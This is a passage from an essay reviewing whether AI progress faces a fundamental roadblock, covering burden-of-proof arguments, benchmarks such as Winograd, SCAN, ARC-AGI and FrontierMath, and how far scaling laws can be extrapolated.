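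This comparison is too generous, because astronomers couldn't choose where Neptune was, while the designers of a test can keep making it harder until current models fail. Failure on the day of release is therefore weak evidence of a lasting limit. A forecast that models will still fail after several years of work would be much riskier. Scores on the third version were near zero when the essay appeared and have since risen a great deal. The series is still progressive as a way of measuring intelligence, because the definition came first and people learned something from each version about what models lacked.

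Lakatos's test doesn't settle who is right. He insisted that a degenerating programme can recover, so a critic who has made nothing but excuses for ten years may still be correct about the roadblock, but hasn't given anyone else a reason to believe in it.

### The burden of proof

Each side tends to think the other has to prove its case. In Bayesian terms, they disagree about the starting probability, since an initially improbable claim needs a large likelihood ratio to become believable.

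In the 2021 essay *Forecasting transformative AI*, Karnofsky starts from a common reaction to forecasts of transformative AI, "That's too wild", which he shared. He thinks this reaction usually rests on some simple way of looking at things that makes the claim improbable. For example, a founder who says their company will be the next Google has to explain what sets it apart from all the other start-ups whose founders thought the same. So Karnofsky looked for comparisons like this that would give transformative AI a low starting probability.

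The most useful estimate uses almost no information about AI except how long people have tried to build it and how much effort they have put in. They began only in about 1956, so their failure so far is weaker evidence against success in the next few decades than thousands of years of failure would be. The simplest rule of this type, which Laplace devised to estimate whether the sun will rise tomorrow, gives a chance of about 19% that something which hasn't happened in 65 years will happen in the next 15. A report that Karnofsky cites refines the method and puts the probability of AGI at 8% by 2036, 13% by 2060 and 20% by 2100.

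His own probabilities for transformative AI by the same dates were more than 10%, about 50% and about two thirds. Going from 20% to two thirds takes a likelihood ratio of 8. One pass on the critic's named test would be more than enough if it bore on the date of arrival as directly as it did on the roadblock. With results like the one in speech, it would take a dozen independent ones. He concludes that the burden is real but not enormous. Most of the analyses he relies on came from Open Philanthropy, which he helped to lead, and they concern when AI will arrive. A low probability of arrival by 2100 could reflect slow progress without any roadblock, so these figures are at best a rough guide to the starting probability of a roadblock.

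The sceptic can reply that the optimist is predicting something that has never happened. "No roadblock exists" is also a claim about every ability, including those nobody has a test for, and a single exception would make it false, which is a good reason not to assert it with confidence. But "a roadblock exists somewhere" is just as hard to check, because no progress short of the top of the scale can refute it. If both sides start at 50%, being 95% sure of a roadblock requires evidence that is 19 times as likely if a roadblock exists as if none does, and being 95% sure that there is none requires equally strong evidence in the other direction. Gains on tasks that critics never said were impossible are far weaker evidence than that, and so is the fact that machines still fall short of people.

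Some sceptics accept these terms and give probabilities. *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* holds, "not super strongly", that people don't yet have the ideas needed for AGI. It gives a 3% to 10% chance of AGI in the next 10 to 15 years, although its author dislikes stating probabilities because readers copy them from one another and a single number hides the reasoning behind it. Karnofsky put the chance over a similar span at a little over 10%.

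## What became of limits that critics named in advance

A critic who builds a test around a particular limit risks more than one who gives a probability, because a machine may pass the test. In each case below, someone published both the limit and a way to test it before machines produced the result that counts. If a paper introduced a test and reported that the machines of its day failed it, only later results count. This excludes Bar-Hillel's sentence about the box in the pen, which was an example and not a scored test.

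### The Winograd Schema Challenge

The computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed a test of common sense in 2011 and published a fuller version with Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern in 2012. It consists of pairs of sentences like these:

- The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large.
- The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too small.

"It" means the trophy in the first sentence and the suitcase in the second. The examiner picks one sentence of each pair at random and asks the program what "it" refers to. A program that ignores the changed word, for example by always choosing the nearest noun, would get one sentence of each pair right and the other wrong, so it scores 50% on average. People score about 95%. Levesque thought a program would need to know about sizes and containers, and reason with that knowledge, to do as well as people.

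*The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) reports that six systems entered the only competition, in 2016, and that the best got 58% on a related set of 60 pronoun problems. Most of the others contained only the knowledge needed for the published examples and did no better than chance on new ones. *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023) dates the first score above chance on the original sentences to 2018, when a system got 57.1%. Language models reached 72.5% in May 2019 and 90.1% that November, after further training on similar problems.

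Davis, Morgenstern and Gary Marcus, who helped write the 2022 paper, accept that machines have beaten the test but deny that this showed common sense. They point out that 37 of the 273 sentences in the standard set are easy to solve by association. In one, the reader must decide whether a storm-damaged roof or the tree that fell on it needs to be "repaired", and people usually repair roofs. But these sentences explain little of the result, because a system that got all 37 right and guessed the rest would score only 57%.

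Their other reasons are better. Yanai Elazar and colleagues found in 2021 that models' scores fell significantly after the scoring was tightened and corrected for clues in the sentences and for what the models had picked up in training. Kocijan and colleagues add that a model trained on pronoun problems may use the fact that large things don't fit into small ones to resolve a pronoun, but fail to use it when planning how to pack a box.

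Critics had raised the same doubt before the result. In February 2011 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter warned Davis by email that the challenge would produce clever techniques for one narrow type of sentence. Ed Hovy, a language researcher, predicted that a smart graduate student would solve the challenge, and the first system to do much better than chance came from Vid Kocijan, then a graduate student. The test's designers, who hadn't shared these doubts, now admit that they were wrong to assume that a machine must resolve pronouns the way people do.

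They recommend broader tests, such as answering open questions about a long document or carrying out a new task from spoken or written instructions. Language models now do both every day, though not always reliably, so the objection about models trained for a single task is much weaker than it was in 2022.

### Lake and Baroni on recombining known parts

In 1988 Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn argued that thought is systematic. Someone who understands "run", "run twice" and "jump" also understands "jump twice". They held that neural networks lack this property and so are poor models of the mind.

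Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni turned the argument into a benchmark called SCAN in *Generalization without Systematicity* (2017). SCAN has 20,910 commands built from 13 words, and the network must translate each into a sequence of actions. For example, "jump opposite left and walk thrice" means turn left twice, jump once and walk three times. Lake and Baroni trained recurrent networks, which read a command one word at a time, and tested them in several ways.

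1. When the test commands were a random fifth of the total, the best network got 99.8% right.
2. When the training commands needed at most 22 actions and the test commands needed 24 to 48, the best score was 20.8%.
3. When the network saw "jump" only on its own, along with every command for the other verbs, the best score on longer commands with "jump" was 1.2%.

"Jump" made up about a tenth of the training examples, so the third result isn't due to a lack of practice. Adding composed "jump" commands to the training helped only gradually, with the network getting 38% of the remaining ones right after seeing eight and 88% after seeing 32. A learner that had worked out the rule for "twice" wouldn't have needed these examples. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018), which Baroni co-wrote, replied that SCAN doesn't necessarily test strong generalisation, and proposed the reverse task of recovering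 the command from the actions.

*Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) describes one of two later approaches that raised the scores. Researchers gave a language model eight examples of splitting a long command into short ones and 14 examples of translating short ones. According to *From Frege to chatGPT* (2024), this raised GPT-3's score on a hard version of SCAN from 16.7% to 99.7%. The improvement is impressive, but people supplied the method of splitting commands, which is a large part of the skill being tested.

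Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, trained a small transformer on 100,000 short exercises, each in a different invented language. In every exercise, the network was shown a few translated phrases and had to translate new ones, which gave it practice at picking up rules quickly. The best network then followed the rules perfectly on a new invented language, where 25 people had followed them 80.7% of the time. With the same kind of training, adapted to SCAN, a network also solved the "jump" test.

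| SCAN test | Recurrent networks, 2017 | Language model with worked examples, 2022 | Transformer trained on many exercises, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random commands | 99.8% | | 99.98% |
| New verb "jump" | 1.2% | | 99.78% |
| Longer action sequences | 20.8% | 99.7% | 0% |

Lake and Baroni now say they have answered Fodor and Pylyshyn, using an ordinary network and no hand-written rules. They also say that their network handles new exercises only if these resemble the ones it practised on, as the zero in the table suggests. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (2025) and *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* (2026) dispute that the challenge has been answered. The 2026 paper reports that even the "perfectly systematic" network makes unsystematic errors, both on the original invented language and on versions with slightly different rules. These errors count against the word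 "perfectly", but people broke the rules about a fifth of the time, so occasional errors don't by themselves make the network less systematic than a person.

### Marcus's ten concerns and his report card

In January 2018, Marcus wrote in *Deep Learning* that deep learning "may well be approaching a wall" and listed ten concerns. He thought it needs too much data, transfers little from one task to another, handles nested structure badly and struggles with inferences that go beyond the text. He also thought it is hard to inspect, makes poor use of prior knowledge, can't tell causes from correlations, assumes a stable world, can't be fully trusted and is difficult to engineer with.

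Marcus introduced most of his ten limits with "thus far", so they describe deep learning as of 2018 rather than predict its future. Few came with a test, so we can't count how many of the ten held up. Some of his examples can be checked. He asked whether Prince William is taller than his baby son, whether you can make a salad out of a polyester shirt, and whether a pin stuck into a carrot leaves a hole in the carrot or in the pin. As far as he knew, nobody had tried to answer such questions with deep learning. Language models now answer them easily. He also wrote that deep learning lacked a mechanism for learning a made-up word from a definition, which language models can now do.

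Gary Marcus's deepest concern was that neural networks would fail to generalize beyond their training data. *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* (2018) illustrates this with an experiment he had run in 1997. He trained small networks to repeat binary numbers, using only even numbers as examples. The networks learned to repeat even numbers, including some new ones, but answered 14 when he gave them 15. Even numbers always end in 0 in binary, so the part of the network that produced the last digit had learned only to produce 0. Adding units or layers didn't help.

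A language model can easily repeat 15, but its training text contains plenty of odd numbers. Developers have mostly dealt with the problem by widening the training data until few ordinary questions lie outside it. This helps users, but it doesn't show whether the models can generalize beyond their training data in the way the 1997 networks couldn't. Testing that requires problems unlike anything in the training data, which Chollet aimed to provide with ARC-AGI.

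In March 2022 Marcus published "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall". Two years later he reviewed about twenty of its claims in *Two years later, deep learning is still faced with the same fundamental challenges*. He marked most of them "still true" and the rest as open, and wrote that he would only update the examples and soften the title slightly.

Some of those grades are fair. Marcus had written that nobody knew whether scaling laws, the fitted formulas that relate a model's error to its size and data, would hold forever, and nobody did. He had also noted that no radiologist had yet lost a job to AI, although Geoffrey Hinton had predicted in 2016 that deep learning would replace them. But he could call claims such as "we are still a long way from machines that can genuinely understand human language" true whatever happened, because he had set no standard for judging them. At least one grade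 is too generous. Marcus wrote that there was "still no commercial rollout" of driverless cars, when Waymo was already selling driverless rides in Phoenix and San Francisco.

Marcus also suggested that systems combining networks with symbolic rules might do better, and cited AlphaGeometry, a program of that type which solved olympiad geometry problems. But Gemini achieved its gold-medal result at the 2025 olympiad by writing proofs in ordinary language, without a symbolic engine. Marcus hasn't changed his overall view. The newspaper Expansión reported in September 2026 that he disputed claims that OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6 Astra, amounts to AGI.

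### Apple's puzzles

In June 2025 Parshin Shojaee, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which tested models that write out long reasoning before they answer. They used puzzles that can be made harder one step at a time. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With *n* disks, this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so three disks need 7 moves and ten need 1,023.

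The reasoning models did better than ordinary ones on puzzles of medium size, but beyond a certain size their accuracy fell to zero. Near that point they also began to write less reasoning, although they had room for more. Giving them the solution method barely helped. Apple's researchers took this as a sign of a basic limit on the models' ability to reason.

Alex Lawsen replied within days that the experiment had two faults. First, the researchers had marked the models as failing a river-crossing puzzle in cases where its rules make it impossible, with six or more pairs of people and a boat for three. Second, the models had to print every move, and a long enough list exceeds their maximum output length. When asked instead for a short program that prints the moves, they could produce one for the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks.

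The objection about the river is decisive for those puzzles, but the one about length explains only part of the Hanoi result. If a move takes about ten tokens (words or parts of words), a model limited to 64,000 tokens has room for the 4,095 moves of 12 disks but not for the 8,191 moves of 13. The models began to fail earlier, at around eight to ten disks. Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues later repeated both experiments. Their models solved river puzzles with more than a hundred pairs once these were solvable, but still had trouble with Hanoi at around eight disks, even when they could work in stages.

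Part of the collapse may only be small errors adding up, as they do in any long chain of steps. A model that gets each move right 99% of the time would solve the puzzle with three disks 93% of the time, with seven disks 28% of the time, and with ten disks almost never.

In November 2025 Elliot Meyerson and colleagues used this idea to solve the 20-disk puzzle, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without an error. A program asked a language model for one move at a time, repeated each question until one answer was clearly ahead of the others, and included the new position in the next question. The model no longer had to carry out a long procedure alone, so a critic can say that the program did the part that the model couldn't. Engineers can therefore work around the collapse, though doing so here took more than a million questions to the model.

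### Chollet's definition of intelligence

François Chollet distinguishes skill from intelligence. A program can be superb at chess because its developers built in the rules of good play or because it has played millions of games, but in either case we cannot infer from its skill how it would cope with a new game. In the 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence*, he therefore defines intelligence as efficiency at acquiring new skills. A system is more intelligent if it learns harder and more varied tasks from less built-in knowledge and less experience. If two systems learn to play a card game equally well, one after ten hands and the other after ten million, the first is more intelligent.

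He designed the puzzles of the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI, to measure this. They use only knowledge that small children have, such as what an object is and how to count. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. In this invented example, 0 is an empty cell, 2 is red and 5 is grey.

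```
Example 1        Example 2        Test
2 0 0 5 0        0 0 0 0 0        0 2 0 0 5
0 0 0 0 0        0 2 0 0 0        2 0 5 0 0

becomes          becomes          becomes
2 2 2 5 0        0 0 0 0 0        ?
0 0 0 0 0        0 2 2 2 2
```

A line extends to the right from the red cell until it reaches a grey cell or the edge. The answer is therefore 0 2 2 2 5 in the top row and 2 2 5 0 0 in the bottom row. The real puzzles have grids of up to 30 by 30 cells and ten colours. The solver gets two attempts, and an answer with a single wrong cell gets no credit. Every puzzle has its own rule, so memorising the answers to old ones helps little.

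### Versions 1 and 2 of ARC-AGI

Language models made little progress on the first version of Chollet's ARC benchmark for five years. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020, and GPT-4o, a much larger model, scored about 5% in 2024. Up to then, Chollet was right that making language models bigger would hardly improve their scores.

Two other techniques did help. Entrants to a 2024 competition adjusted a model's parameters using each puzzle's examples before it answered. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best open-source entry scored 53.5% this way. In December 2024 OpenAI's o3, which wrote out long chains of reasoning and made many attempts, scored 87.5% at thousands of dollars per puzzle. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, later verified a score of 98% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro at 52 cents per puzzle.

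Chollet called o3's result a genuine breakthrough in adapting to new tasks, but didn't consider o3 to be AGI. He has said that AGI will have arrived when nobody can come up with tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. A long, failed search for such tasks would therefore count against his position, though he gives no date by which the search should end.

High scores on version 1 don't require broad abilities. Vahdati and colleagues cite a network with only 7 million parameters that scored 45% but could do nothing except solve puzzles of this kind. A high score is better evidence of broad abilities when it comes from a large language model that can also write code and translate, but even then the puzzles may not be new to the model. ARC Prize noticed that Gemini 3's written reasoning used the benchmark's usual number for each colour, although the prompt hadn't mentioned this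 numbering. The model had evidently seen many such puzzles in training.

Version 2 came out in March 2025 with puzzles that combine several rules or apply a rule differently depending on context. The best models at the time scored below 5%. Less than a year later, Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 84.6%, at a cost of about $14 per puzzle. A panel of people can solve every puzzle, but the average person solves 60%.

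Vahdati and colleagues still see a fundamental limit. They found that methods of every type lost half to two thirds of their score between version 1 and version 2, and concluded that all are weak at combining rules. But low early scores on a test designed to defeat current systems are weak evidence of a lasting limit, and by their own figures the leading model had nearly caught up within a year. Their better point is that the winner of a contest that limited computing power needed hundreds of thousands of artificial practice puzzles to reach 24%, which isn't efficient learning in Chollet's sense.

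### Version 3 and its two scores

The third version replaces the grids with small video games that come without instructions, so the player has to work out by trial what the buttons do and what the goal is. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) lists exploration, planning and memory among the new abilities this requires. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025) describes six games from a 2025 preview, each with eight to ten levels that keep adding new mechanics. An agent could take up to 96,000 steps in one of the hidden games. The full version bases scores on how many actions an agent takes compared with how many people need, so an agent that finds the solution by chance after thousands of tries scores very little.

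When the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark was released in March 2026, people could solve all its games, and the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. The best entry in the preview had scored 12.58%, but on different games. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) called the benchmark the only one of its kind that was not yet saturated. ARC Prize reported scores of 30.16% for Claude Opus 5 in July and 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra on 3 September.

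| Version | Release | Best score around release | Best later score | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | November 2019 | 0% (GPT-3, 2020) | 98% (2026) | 77% for an average online worker |
| 2 | March 2025 | Below 5% | 84.6% (February 2026) | 60% for an average person |
| 3 | March 2026 | 0.50% | 62.7% (September 2026) | 100% of games solvable |

On the same day in September, Astra also scored 99.9%. The scores differ because of the harness, the program that connects a model to a test. It shows the model each screen, carries out the action the model chooses, and selects what to keep when the record of past moves gets too long for the model to process at once. Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness, which works the same way for every model, and 99.9% with one that uses OpenAI's own features for managing that record. OpenAI announced that Astra had saturated the benchmark, while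 ARC Prize treats the lower score as the fair comparison with other models.

What the gap means depends on which limit a critic claimed. If the claim was that learned models can't work out the rules and goal of an unfamiliar game, the standard score of 62.7% is already strong evidence against it, and the higher score adds little. If the claim was that a model can't keep track of what it has learned over a long task, the standard score shows that this weakness remains, and the higher score shows that software around the model can make up for it.

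Whether that software counts as ordinary refinement is a matter of judgement. It looks like a refinement, much like letting a transformer write down intermediate steps, because choosing what to keep and what to summarise is just as useful in a long programming task and gives the model no information about the rules of any game. If engineers had designed the software for these games, Astra's near-perfect score would partly reflect their intelligence. A critic who still counts the software as a new ingredient should accept that the missing ingredient was easy to add.

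Neither score measures intelligence as Chollet defines it, because his definition takes account of experience. OpenAI hasn't disclosed how many similar games Astra practised on. If it practised on millions, it may have become skilled at a type of game without becoming much better at learning.

### FrontierMath Tier 4

Hard mathematics is a different case, because the people who made the test were not defending a limit. Epoch AI commissioned mathematicians to write FrontierMath, a set of original problems with answers that a computer can check. In 2024, Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, looked at some of the hardest problems in the first set and expected that AI would not solve them for at least several years. In July 2025, Epoch added Tier 4, an even harder group of 50 research-level problems, and the best model solved about 5% of them.

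In June 2026 Epoch published a corrected version of FrontierMath, after finding errors in 42% of its problems. In September GPT-6 Astra solved 42 of the 43 problems in the new version's Tier 4. It later solved the last one too, according to the news site QbitAI, and Epoch declared the tier saturated.

OpenAI paid for much of FrontierMath and has had access to many of its problems and solutions. But Epoch kept some back, and a model that relied on having seen the answers would have done badly on those, so the score is probably genuine. It measures performance on problems with known answers, and finding such an answer is easier than deciding which question is worth asking. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* notes that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, and Tier 4 took about 14 months.

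### Carlini's request and the limits still claimed

The security researcher Nicholas Carlini thinks that anyone who believes in a fundamental limit should choose a specific line now and be willing to admit they were wrong if a model crosses it. *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"* (Carlini, 2025) describes how he did this himself. Until about 2021 he regarded language models as toys. He was fairly sure that training on the next word would never produce a model of the world, or text that stayed coherent for more than a few paragraphs. He writes that he was "clearly and obviously wrong". He wrote this a week before joining Anthropic, which gives him an interest in the matter, but he had already changed his mind by then.

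Carlini offers four lines for sceptics who have none of their own, and considers three of them partly crossed already.

One limit critics named was that models can't think more than a fixed number of steps ahead. Models largely overcome this by writing out their reasoning. Another was that a model can't be better than its training data, but in experiments, models trained on the games of weak chess players played better than any of those players. Weak players make different mistakes from one another, so a model that picks the most common move in a given type of position avoids many of them.

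The third limit is that models can't learn from a few examples, and whether that is true depends on what "learn" means. A model that solves an ARC puzzle from three examples does learn from them, in the sense that it finds a rule it wasn't given. But it got that ability by training on an enormous amount of text. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens, roughly 100,000 times as many words as a child hears in its first ten years or so. Critics who say that machines need far more data than people are still right about training.

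The last limit Carlini names, which he thinks might hold, is that language models can't produce new knowledge. He admits that this is hard to state precisely, because most new ideas apply old ones to a different problem. The claim has since become harder to defend. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, many of them with proofs that a computer can check. OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors, and mathematicians haven't had time to judge how much of the work is important.

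Critics also say that models lack continual learning, because their parameters stay fixed after training while people keep learning. In 2025 Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues at MIT had a model write its own study notes on new texts and then train on them. Its accuracy on questions about those texts rose from 33% to 47%, but it forgot earlier texts as it studied later ones. Most products avoid the problem by letting the model keep written notes. Astra's two scores show how much good notes can help within one game, but a colleague who relied on notes for everything would not gain much skill over a year. Of the limits discussed here, this one has the strongest case, though it still lacks a widely accepted test.

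Reliability is harder to judge, because people who call models unreliable seldom give an error rate. Help Net Security reported in September 2026 that, by OpenAI's own count, people had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks its agents completed successfully. That is a serious weakness in practice, but a claim about a fundamental limit would have to name an error rate that learned systems will never reach, such as one serious error in 10,000 contracts.

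Marcus has since made the kind of commitment Carlini asks for. In December 2024, he and Miles Brundage bet on whether AI would manage at least eight of ten listed tasks by the end of 2027. The tasks include learning almost any new video game within hours, writing legal briefs without invented facts, and making discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize.

Carlini still expects something fundamental to stop language models from improving exponentially, but has "no earthly idea" what it will be. He therefore considers both AGI within three years and a five-year plateau possible. Like the evenly spread roadblock described in the previous section, his belief has the drawback that no single result can refute it.

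### Counting the cases

Seven of the tests above had scores and a claimed limit: the Winograd sentences, SCAN's new verb, SCAN's longer sequences, the Tower of Hanoi and the three versions of ARC-AGI. This excludes FrontierMath, because nobody claimed a limit for it, and most of Marcus's concerns, because they had no pass mark. The best scores on all seven are no longer near where they started. Learned systems now do well on four without special help. On SCAN's longer sequences, the Tower of Hanoi and ARC-AGI-3, the best results depend on prompts or software that people designed around the model.

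A count of seven out of seven makes the critics' record look worse than it is, because limits that fell are more likely to end up on such a list. When a limit falls, it makes news and somebody writes its history, as Kocijan and colleagues did for the Winograd sentences, whereas a limit that holds usually produces nothing to report. Suppose that critics name 100 limits and machines overcome 30 of them within ten years. If half of those 30 become well known but only one in twenty of the other 70 do, a reader will hear of 15 that fell and three or four that held. About 80% of the limits the reader knows of will have fallen, compared with 30% of all the limits the critics named.

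Requiring a scored test adds to the bias, because engineers can work towards a score and a public benchmark with a prize attracts thousands of them, while nobody competes to refute a vague claim about understanding. Almost all the late successes also came from transformers trained on huge amounts of text, so the cases are closer to one or two independent surprises than to seven.

A fair count of how often critics' predictions fail would require listing every limit they published in a given year, with a test for each, and following them all for a fixed time. Nobody seems to have done this. The existing record is good evidence against the particular limits that AI systems have since passed, and good reason to be less confident in similar ones, but it can't be used to work out what share of critics' predictions fail.

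## How far past trends can be extended

The limits machines have already passed don't show how many more they will pass. People usually forecast later gains by extending a trend. Some trends relate a model's error to the data and computing power used to train it, and others track ability over time. Trends in error are more regular, but few people care about error for its own sake.

### Error and training data

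In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017) fitted scaling laws for error against the amount of training data. At the Chinese search company Baidu, they trained networks for translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition, roughly doubling the portion of the data used each time. At each step they looked for the network size that did best. The experiments took about 50 years of processor time.

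The general formula is

error = *a* × *m*⁻ᵇ + *c*,

where *m* is the number of training examples and *a*, *b* and *c* are constants fitted to the results. The floor *c* is the error that remains however much data there is, and the exponent *b* determines how fast the rest shrinks. Halving the part above the floor takes *k* times the data, where *k*⁻ᵇ = 1/2, so

*k* = 2^(1/*b*).

If *b* is 0.35, *k* is 2^2.86, or about 7. If *b* is 0.1, *k* is 2^10, or about 1,000. Hestness and colleagues found an even wider range of exponents.

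| Task | Measure of error | Exponent *b* | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification | Label not among five guesses | 0.49 | 4 times |
| Image classification | First guess wrong | 0.31 | 9 times |
| Speech recognition | Wrong characters | 0.30 | 10 times |
| Translation | Wrong words or parts of words | 0.13 | 220 times |
| Predicting the next character | Cross-entropy | 0.09 | 1,600 times |
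| Predicting the next word | Cross-entropy | 0.07 | 20,000 times or more |

Cross-entropy is higher when a model gave less probability to the text that actually followed. Better network designs lowered the error by a roughly constant factor but didn't make the curves steeper, and Hestness and colleagues found nothing that did.

The exponents in the table come from curves fitted without a floor. Hestness and colleagues fitted a floor only to translation networks of fixed size, which run out of capacity as the data grows. Small speech networks also levelled off, at around 170 hours of audio for one with 1.7 million parameters and around 860 hours for one with 6 million. A bigger network removes this kind of floor, so it isn't a fundamental limit. Other floors are permanent, for example because nobody can predict the next word of a text with certainty. Hestness and colleagues expected most real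 tasks to have such a floor, but had reached one only in toy problems.

A distant floor is very hard to detect. The table compares two invented curves, 40*m*⁻⁰·³⁰ + 2 and 42*m*⁻⁰·²⁷, where *m* is the amount of data as a multiple of the starting amount.

| Training data | Error with a 2% floor | Error with no floor |
|---|---|---|
| Starting amount | 42.0% | 42.0% |
| 10 times | 22.0% | 22.6% |
| 100 times | 12.0% | 12.1% |
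| 1,000 times | 7.0% | 6.5% |
| 1,000,000 times | 2.6% | 1.0% |

Hestness and colleagues varied the amount of data by a factor of 100 to 1,000. Over that range the two curves differ by at most about half a percentage point, which noise could easily hide. A long run of regular gains therefore shows that the floor isn't close, but gives little idea of where it is.

### Scaling laws since 2017

*A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales* (2019) extended the method to predict error from data size and model size together. *Scaling Laws for Deep Learning* (2021) notes that OpenAI's researchers then found very similar results for language models at a much larger scale. In their 2020 paper, they advised developers to use most of any extra computing power to make models bigger. Two years later, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind concluded that the model and its training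 text should grow in equal proportion. Their model Chinchilla outperformed a model four times its size that was trained with the same computing power but much less text.

Hoffmann and colleagues' formula has a floor and one term for each resource:

error = 1.69 + 406/*N*^0.34 + 411/*D*^0.28,

where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of tokens of text. If developers run out of new text, the last term stops shrinking however large they make the model. But that term is already small. Meta's largest Llama 3 model has 405 billion parameters and trained on about 15 trillion tokens, which by this formula puts it within 8% of the floor. The constants came from different text, so this is only a rough figure. Models have become much more capable since then, although there was little left to gain on this measure.

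The theory behind the laws is incomplete. *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (2021) derives an exponent of exactly 1 for some cases where one resource is fixed and the other grows very large. The small exponents that matter in practice still come mainly from experiments.

By 2026 developers were also scaling up both training on problems with checkable answers and the amount of reasoning a model writes before it answers. The scaling laws for these are newer. In 2025 Devvrit Khatri, Lovish Madaan and colleagues studied training on checkable problems in experiments that used more than 400,000 hours of processor time, and found that S-shaped curves fitted the results well. Some changes to the training raised the curve's ceiling, while others only helped the model approach the same ceiling sooner. Outsiders can't easily check whether any of these laws hold for the largest systems, because leading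 developers rarely publish the size of their models or data.

### Lower error and new abilities

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024 that people misread scaling laws. The laws predict how well a model will guess the next word, whereas users care about what it can do. New abilities had appeared as models grew, but Narayanan and Kapoor knew of no regularity for predicting which abilities would come next, or whether any would. They reasoned that if models can do little beyond the tasks in their training text, more text will stop helping once it adds no new tasks. They saw "virtually no chance" that scaling alone would lead to AGI.

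Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that abilities often seem to appear suddenly because of how researchers score them. Suppose a task has 20 steps and a model gets credit only if all of them are right. If its error rate per step falls from 40% to 20%, 10%, 5% and 2.5%, its score rises from 0% to 1%, 12%, 36% and 60%. The error rate halves each time, but someone who looks only at the scores will think the ability appeared suddenly. OpenAI used this kind of regularity when it built GPT-4. It correctly predicted how often GPT-4 would solve a set of programming problems, using results from models trained with at most a thousandth of the computing power.

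A trend in scores can be extended to larger models only if smaller models sometimes succeed, since scores of zero show no trend. Language models scored close to zero on the first ARC-AGI puzzles for years while their prediction of text improved enormously. Scores rose sharply when developers added other techniques. Narayanan and Kapoor were therefore right that the laws for text prediction don't forecast abilities, and largely right to doubt scaling *alone*. They also suspected that language models might already have little left to gain from scaling, which gave no reason to expect the fast growth in abilities over the next two years. They did allow that models might learn from their own attempts in areas such as programming, where much of that growth took place.

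### The cost of further gains

The philosopher Toby Ord accepts that the gains are regular but thinks the scaling laws describe a method that scales badly. In Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), he points out that charts of progress usually plot computing power on a scale where each step multiplies it by ten. A straight line on such a chart means that each equal gain in accuracy takes several times as much computing power as the last. Computer scientists normally treat exponential growth in the computing power required as a sign that a problem is intractable, at least for the method in use, because such growth is typical of programs that just try every possibility.

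In OpenAI's 2020 results, error is proportional to computing power raised to the power −0.05, so halving the error takes 2^20, or about a million, times as much computing power. By Epoch AI estimates that Ord cites, developers have used about four times as much computing power each year as the year before, and better algorithms have cut the amount needed for a given result to about a third each year. These savings reduce the computing power needed to reach any given error by the same factor, so halving the error still takes about a million times as much.

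If the computing power used in training keeps growing fourfold a year, it will increase about a millionfold in ten years. A training run a million times larger than one that costs $100 million today would cost about $100 trillion, close to the world's annual output, unless computing got much cheaper. The current rate of growth therefore can't last for decades.

However, the factor of a million is partly due to how Ord measures error. His figure is for halving the total error, including a floor that no model could remove because text is partly unpredictable. In Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, halving only the error above this floor takes about 90 times the computing power, or about 50 times with the corrected fit that Epoch researchers published in 2024. A curve that approaches a floor has to bend away from a straight line, so the bend in Chinchilla's curve, which Ord considers bad news,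 is to be expected.

Small reductions in error can also make a big difference to what a model can do, as Akshit Sinha and colleagues argued in 2025. A model that gets 1% of steps wrong has an even chance of completing a task of 69 steps, and one that gets 0.5% wrong has the same chance at 138 steps. Halving the error per step doubles the length of task a model can complete, so steady halving would make that length grow exponentially.

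Ord himself also argues that there was a lot of room to spend more, that systems able to do much of the world's work would be worth far more than they cost, and that profits may rise faster than accuracy. He adds that people learn without reading an internet's worth of text, so a much more efficient way of learning must be possible. On his account, then, high cost is a limit of present methods, and it becomes a fundamental roadblock only if no ordinary refinement can reduce it enough.

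### METR's time horizons

Extending a trend in AI ability requires a way to measure ability, and it isn't obvious what that should be. Karnofsky, in *Are we "trending toward" transformative AI?* (2021), doubted that anyone could draw a useful chart of how impressive AI is. Computers beat the best chess players long before they could reliably tell dogs from cats, and experts disagreed about whether the same result was huge or minor. He preferred to extend trends in underlying causes, such as the size and cost of models. Similarly, water at 150°F isn't bubbling, but someone who watches the thermometer and knows about 212°F can predict that it will boil. But nobody knows what the equivalent threshold is for AI. Karnofsky mentioned the possibility that machines would first master tasks that take a person one second, then those that take ten, but thought that even this might be a confusing guide.

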